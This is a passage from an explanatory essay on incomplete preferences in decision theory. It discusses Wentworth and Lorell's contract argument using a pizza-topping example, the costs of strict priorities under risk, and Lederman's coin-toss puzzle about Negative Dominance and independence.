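| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. As a pair, they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. With these chances, the contract raises John's average utility by 0.08 and David's by about 0.03.

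The contract could be a bad deal for David if the trader offered many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. In the example, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of 7/9, decided by a single random draw when they sign. The chance of anchovy is then the same as it was with vetoes, but 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 0.048 on average.

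They argue that the same method works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. If no three options fit it, the committee can treat its unranked options as ties, and a utility function represents its preferences. A committee that keeps signing contracts until there is nothing left to gain therefore ends up acting like a single utility maximiser.

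For the two jobs, A corresponds to mushroom, A plus 0.5 to pepperoni and B to anchovy. Under the contract, the ranking would be A plus 0.5 first, B second and A third. A single weight of between about 0.44 and 0.5 on meaning would give the same ranking. Merging the subagents means narrowing the range of exchange rates, eventually to one.

### Whether one person could make the contract

The gain depends on which option the committee starts with. If John and David already had an anchovy pizza, they would never swap it for mushroom, so the contract would have no mushroom to replace with pepperoni. It could only take away David's anchovy, so he would refuse to sign. Similarly, someone already in job B gains nothing by agreeing to rank B between the two versions of A. The argument is strongest for people who commit before they know which options they will have.

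Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their subagents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. They suggest that this could make sense if evolution or a designer shaped the preferences in advance. The combination is strange for a person who can plan. Suppose only people in job B can apply for A plus 0.5. Someone in job A who refuses every incomparable job will stay there, but someone who plans ahead will move to B and then to A plus 0.5, because the whole plan is better than staying. They don't need to decide whether B is better than A, so their preferences can stay incomplete.

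In the pizza example, foresight isn't enough, because the contract only improves John and David's odds. Whatever toppings the trader offers, the contract never gives them a pizza they both prefer to the one they would have had with vetoes. It sometimes replaces mushroom with anchovy and sometimes anchovy with pepperoni.

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a similar problem in 2010. In terms of the two jobs, imagine a choice between two gambles on the same coin:

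| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Improved gamble | B plus 0.5 | A plus 0.5 |

The improved gamble seems clearly preferable because it gives the same chances of better versions of the same jobs. Yet taking either gamble also seems reasonable, because the two give incomparable jobs however the coin lands. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman, 2023) favours the improved gamble. A rule that allowed either could have the odd result of letting people ignore averages even in gambles that involve only one good. If Lederman is right, the pizza contract is a real improvement even though no single series of offers reveals it.

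The contract also depends on John and David agreeing about which offers to expect. The right probability for David's veto depends on the offers, so if they expect different ones, they might not find a contract that suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. This is less of a problem for one person with several utility functions, who presumably has a single set of beliefs.

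Enforcement is more difficult. Once the random draw has taken away David's veto, he would like it back, and only the contract stops him. No court enforces agreements within a mind, so a subagent that cares about security could agree to give up its veto and then use it anyway. But if the utility functions only describe an unsettled exchange rate, the person has no subagents who could break the agreement. The person just has to adopt a policy and stick to it, like someone who picks an arbitrary weight and acts as if it had always been theirs.

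People are more likely to do this for choices they make often. Forced choices between headsets, which became more consistent with practice, may be an example. Someone who chooses a career once or twice has few future trades to gain from, so there is little pressure to settle on an exchange rate between meaning and security. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore a good reason to expect fairly complete preferences over groceries, but a poor one for careers.

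### Strict priority under risk

A strict priority can't lead anyone into the swap trap, but it can make a person give up a lot of one good for a tiny expected gain in another. Suppose a person compares gambles by expected security and considers expected meaning only to break ties. One job is certain to score 10 for meaning and 7 for security. Another scores 0 for meaning and 7 for security, with a one in a million chance of scoring 8 for security instead. The person takes the second job, giving up ten points of meaning for an expected gain of one millionth of a point of security.

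In practice, two jobs almost never have exactly the same expected security, so someone who gave security strict priority over meaning would hardly ever let meaning affect their choice, however much they said they valued it. Someone who gave staying alive strict priority over everything else would not cross a road to buy lunch unless staying hungry was at least as dangerous.

No trader can use this to show that the person is inconsistent, because the person ranks every pair of gambles, has transitive preferences, and judges the meaningless job to be better. The objection is that hardly anyone would endorse the ranking after seeing what it implies. People who say that nothing matters more than their lives still cross roads, so they are either exaggerating or ignoring very small risks.

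Someone who ignores one-in-a-million risks of death and takes a million of them, each independent of the others, has about a 63% chance of dying from one. To avoid this, they would have to consider the risks together, and the strict priority would then apply again.

Some philosophers accept strict priorities in ethics. Simon Knutsson cites Jamie Mayerfeld's view that no amount of lifelong bliss for others could counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person. If we extend this view to risk by comparing expected numbers of victims, then reducing the chance of one such torture by one in a billion is worth more than any amount of bliss. A defender could accept this conclusion or apply the priority only to outcomes that are certain, though the restricted priority would give little guidance on most real decisions.

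A finite jump harms the chooser much less. For the person with the 5-point bonus, a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the threshold adds only 0.000005 points, which almost any difference in meaning outweighs.

### A coin toss between two incomparable prizes

For someone with several utility functions, risk can create a preference that seems to come from nowhere. Lederman gives the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of both and, at least for small numbers, values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. She is neither attracted to risk nor averse to it. But she has no preference between what she has now and a trade that gains four of one and loses two of the other. Someone offers her a coin toss:

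| | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |

Suppose Mira's weight on matchsticks runs from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, the heads prize is worth −0.2 and the tails prize 2.2. At 0.7, the values swap. Each prize is therefore incomparable with what she has. But the average value of the two prizes is 1 at every weight, so taking the toss is better under all her utility functions.

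Mira is supposed to want to trade when a coin decides which of the two prizes she gets. This is strange, because if she could choose directly, she would have no preference between keeping her collection and making either trade.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), a companion paper by Lederman, turns this thought into a principle. **Negative Dominance** states that if a person prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Hardly anyone would dispute this for complete preferences, because it then means only that a gamble can't be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

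One might respond that Mira shouldn't judge the toss by its average, since the average hides the fact that she always gains one thing by losing the other. But the same conclusion follows from two weaker assumptions. The first is that Mira values a gamble at its average when only one of the two goods is at stake. The second is independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. The argument writes each prize as a pair, with matchsticks first:

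1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so she prefers the new gamble to what she has.
4. Two of the new prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, and an equal chance of each is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, and an equal chance of each is as good as (4, −2).
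5. By independence, the new gamble is as good as an equal chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2). This is the original coin toss, so Mira must prefer the toss to what she has.

Negative Dominance forbids that preference, so at least one of the assumptions has to go.

### Which assumption to give up

The obvious response for supporters of the multi-utility model for lotteries is to reject Negative Dominance, since the model includes independence. They would say that Mira should take the toss because it is better at every exchange rate she accepts. Lederman replies that she would then have to care about a feature of the whole gamble that neither prize has. This is easier to accept if one prize is better and it is only indeterminate which. The toss could then be determinately better than what she has, even though neither prize is determinately better. People who think the prizes are truly incomparable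 can't use this explanation.

*Share the Sugar* also uses a case with two people to suggest that believers in incomparability should reject Negative Dominance. In one gamble, a coin flip decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In the other, there is an equal chance that both become bankers or that both become artists, with slightly better lives than the artist in the first gamble. Each person has the same chance of each career in both gambles but would have a better life as an artist in the second, so the second is better for each of them. But if the two careers are incomparable, every outcome of one gamble seems incomparable with every outcome of the other. Negative Dominance then implies that the second gamble isn't better overall, even though it is better for each person.

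A different response is to reject independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory without independence, at least for someone who has no preference about any trade between the two goods. In this theory, people prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better prizes. They also value a gamble at its average when they can compare all its prizes with one another. A toss between gaining four of each good and losing two of each is therefore as good as gaining one of each, while Mira's toss remains a hard choice. But the theory implies that two gambles can each be exactly as good as some prize while a mixture of the gambles is not as good as the same mixture of the prizes. Violations of independence are usually explained by people's dislike of risk, but this explanation doesn't apply to Mira, who doesn't dislike risk.

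Keeping Negative Dominance also has a practical drawback if Mira decides about one toss at a time. She may refuse every toss, since she prefers neither prize to what she has. But if she accepted a hundred tosses, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more marbles and more matchsticks. She can prefer the whole series without violating Negative Dominance, because she prefers many of its possible outcomes to what she has. To get the benefit, she has to decide on the series as a whole and not reconsider before each toss, which takes the same kind of planning that protects people from the swap trap.

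Mira could satisfy both principles if she stopped valuing single-good gambles at their averages. Lederman's proof uses a very large set of utility functions, including some with jumps. For example, one function might give 1 to any collection with at least a set minimum of each good and 0 to any other. If her current collection reaches the minimum and neither prize in the toss does, keeping her collection scores higher on that function. Several utility functions with jumps can therefore avoid a conflict that several smooth ones create. But Mira would have to accept much more indecision for the sake of a principle, since she could not compare even an equal chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks with keeping what she has.

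The most drastic response is to require complete preferences. Lederman counts the puzzle as only weak evidence for this requirement. If Mira knows that neither trade is better for her than what she has, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference.
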